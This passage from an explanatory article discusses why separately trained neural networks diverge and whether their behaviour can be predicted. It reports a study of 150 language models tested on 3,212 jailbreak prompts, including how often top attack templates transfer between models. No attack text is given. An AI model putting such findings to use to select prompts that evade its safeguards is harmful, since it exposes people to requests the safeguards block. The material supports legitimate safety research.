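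During training, two runs' predictions on the training images tend to stay close even when their weights move apart. If a difference between the runs changes those predictions, the loss pulls both runs back towards the same labels. Nothing comparable pulls the weights together in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. In the CIFAR-10 map, for example, the runs stayed within a narrow tube even though they started from entirely different random weights, a far larger change than disturbing one weight.

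Some indirect evidence suggests that the disturbed copies made different predictions on new images. All the CIFAR-10 networks reached test accuracies of 88–90%, but combining the outputs of two copies worked better when their internal features differed more. Combining two networks with identical predictions would change nothing, so the copies probably got some different images wrong. Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, though they acknowledge that a better method of matching the units might exist.

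A network that is sensitive to its starting weights can still train successfully. In the digit classifier that Jiménez-González and colleagues studied, tiny differences in the weights grew exponentially at some step sizes. The network reached 90% test accuracy fastest at the step size where this growth began to occur from almost every starting point. Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in their larger networks, so how fast runs separate depends on the setting.

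### Same data, different failures

Models with equal test scores can behave differently on other inputs. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of one language model on the same task. The copies had similar test scores but differed widely on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) described the same problem in several fields and called it underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many solutions training will find.

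Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in safety behaviour in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with the billion-weight DataDecide models, which cover 25 training datasets with three random seeds each. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then tested these models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse in 20 attempts per prompt.

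Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correcting for chance variation between attempts. For models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. Models with different pretraining seeds had the same most effective attack template, out of 91, in only 27% of pairs.

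The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variance in that rate, although the uncertainty is large (12% to 70%). The pretraining run accounted for another 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the initial weights, the data and its order were the same. Only the hardware and software differed from the original run, and the two repeats differed from each other only through tiny variations in the processors' arithmetic. The repeats agreed with the original and with each other only slightly more than models with different seeds did. This resembles the butterfly effect, but in the models' behaviour rather than their weights, so knowing the seed is not enough to predict which prompts a model will fail on.

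Seeds differ more on some behaviours than on others. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 kinds of grammar test under 96 training conditions. In most cases the seeds scored nearly the same, with a median difference of 0.02 in an accuracy-based score, but in a tenth of the cases the difference was at least eight times as large. The few tests with larger differences also tended to have lower accuracy, so seeds may matter most where a model has only partly learned a skill. This fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that, on ordinary text, seeds agree better on common words than on rare ones.

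### What equal predictions reveal about internal workings

Equal predictions do determine one internal quantity. If two networks give an image the same class probabilities, their raw outputs can differ only by a constant added to every class, because the softmax ignores such a constant. The layers before the output can still differ. If the last hidden layer produces features h and the output layer multiplies them by a matrix V, then for any invertible matrix A

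$$Vh=(VA^{-1})(Ah)$$

For any invertible matrix $A$, a network with features $Ah$ and output matrix $VA^{-1}$ makes the same predictions on every input as a network with features $h$ and output matrix $V$. This difference is fairly harmless because both networks contain the same information in a different form.

A bigger problem arises if two networks rely on different evidence, such as whiskers and ears. They would make the same predictions as long as every cat in the chosen images showed both. In the earlier experiment with handwritten digits and a revealing pixel, the difference between the networks trained with SGD and with Muon became obvious only when the two clues conflicted. Detecting such a difference requires either examining the networks' internal features or including inputs that separate the clues.

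Other work tries to forecast the weights rather than the predictions. *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2025) predicts the final weights of 200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs from their first five snapshots, after learning from other runs of the same type of architecture. Of the methods it compares, the one with the smallest error in the weights did not produce the most accurate networks. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) looks only a short way ahead, testing whether the next changes in the weights stay within the directions of recent ones. Neither paper uses the shared path of predictions, and even a good forecast of the weights would not explain how the network uses them.

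### The case for predictability

There is a good argument that the data and the task determine most of what a network learns, so small runs can inform large ones. On CIFAR-10, small and large ResNets follow similar paths, and networks that start from wrong labels rejoin the usual path. The linear theory of Mao and colleagues supports this argument, because in it the inputs and targets determine a curve and random starting weights only scatter the runs around it.

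Developers already rely on this kind of regularity. As *DataDecide* explains, they often choose training data by training small models on each candidate dataset and assuming that the best dataset for small models will also be best for a large one. Hu and colleagues' predictor worked on an architecture it had not been trained on. Even the jailbreak results show a lot of similarity between models. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on models with a different pretraining seed, the prompts succeeded 93% as often.

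However, most of these successes concern averages, which can be regular even if the individual predictions behind them are not. The linear theory also does not show why different architectures would share a path.

### The case for caution

The behaviour that matters most for safety may be rare, and an average over ordinary inputs gives it almost no weight. The jailbreak correlations suggest a limit on how accurate any forecast could be. Suppose each model's pattern of vulnerability has a part common to all models trained on the same data and an independent part. The correlation of 0.811 between two such models is then the common part's share of the variance. A perfect forecast of the common part would correlate at $\sqrt{0.811}$, or 0.90, with any one model, and 19% of the variance would remain unpredictable. Training more small models would not help predict this remainder, because even an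 exact repeat of the large run fails to reproduce it.

Much of the common part is also unremarkable, since some prompts work better than others against almost any model. On 1,212 prompts that combined known templates with known requests, Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request. Models from the same pretraining run correlated more with each other than models from different runs did, and removing these effects widened the gap from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the remaining correlation between models from different runs was at most about 0.48.

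This is a strong argument against predicting a particular model's rare failures from other runs, but they may still be predictable from the model's own pretraining run. Once that run is complete, its pattern of vulnerability is stable. Even when the safety training was repeated, fifty random prompts were enough to identify with 98% accuracy which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from. One can therefore give a finished base model a trial round of safety training, test the result, and expect a repeat of the same training to leave nearly the same weaknesses.

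Researchers choose which inputs to compare paths on, so they can also include unusual ones. One could build a prediction space from jailbreaks, altered images or inputs with conflicting clues, and report the distances for each group separately. Measuring the tube width at each stage of training would then show when runs begin to differ on these inputs. Differences may arise later in training as well as at the start. Chang and colleagues cite work in which branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their last 1% of text refused different requests after identical safety training.
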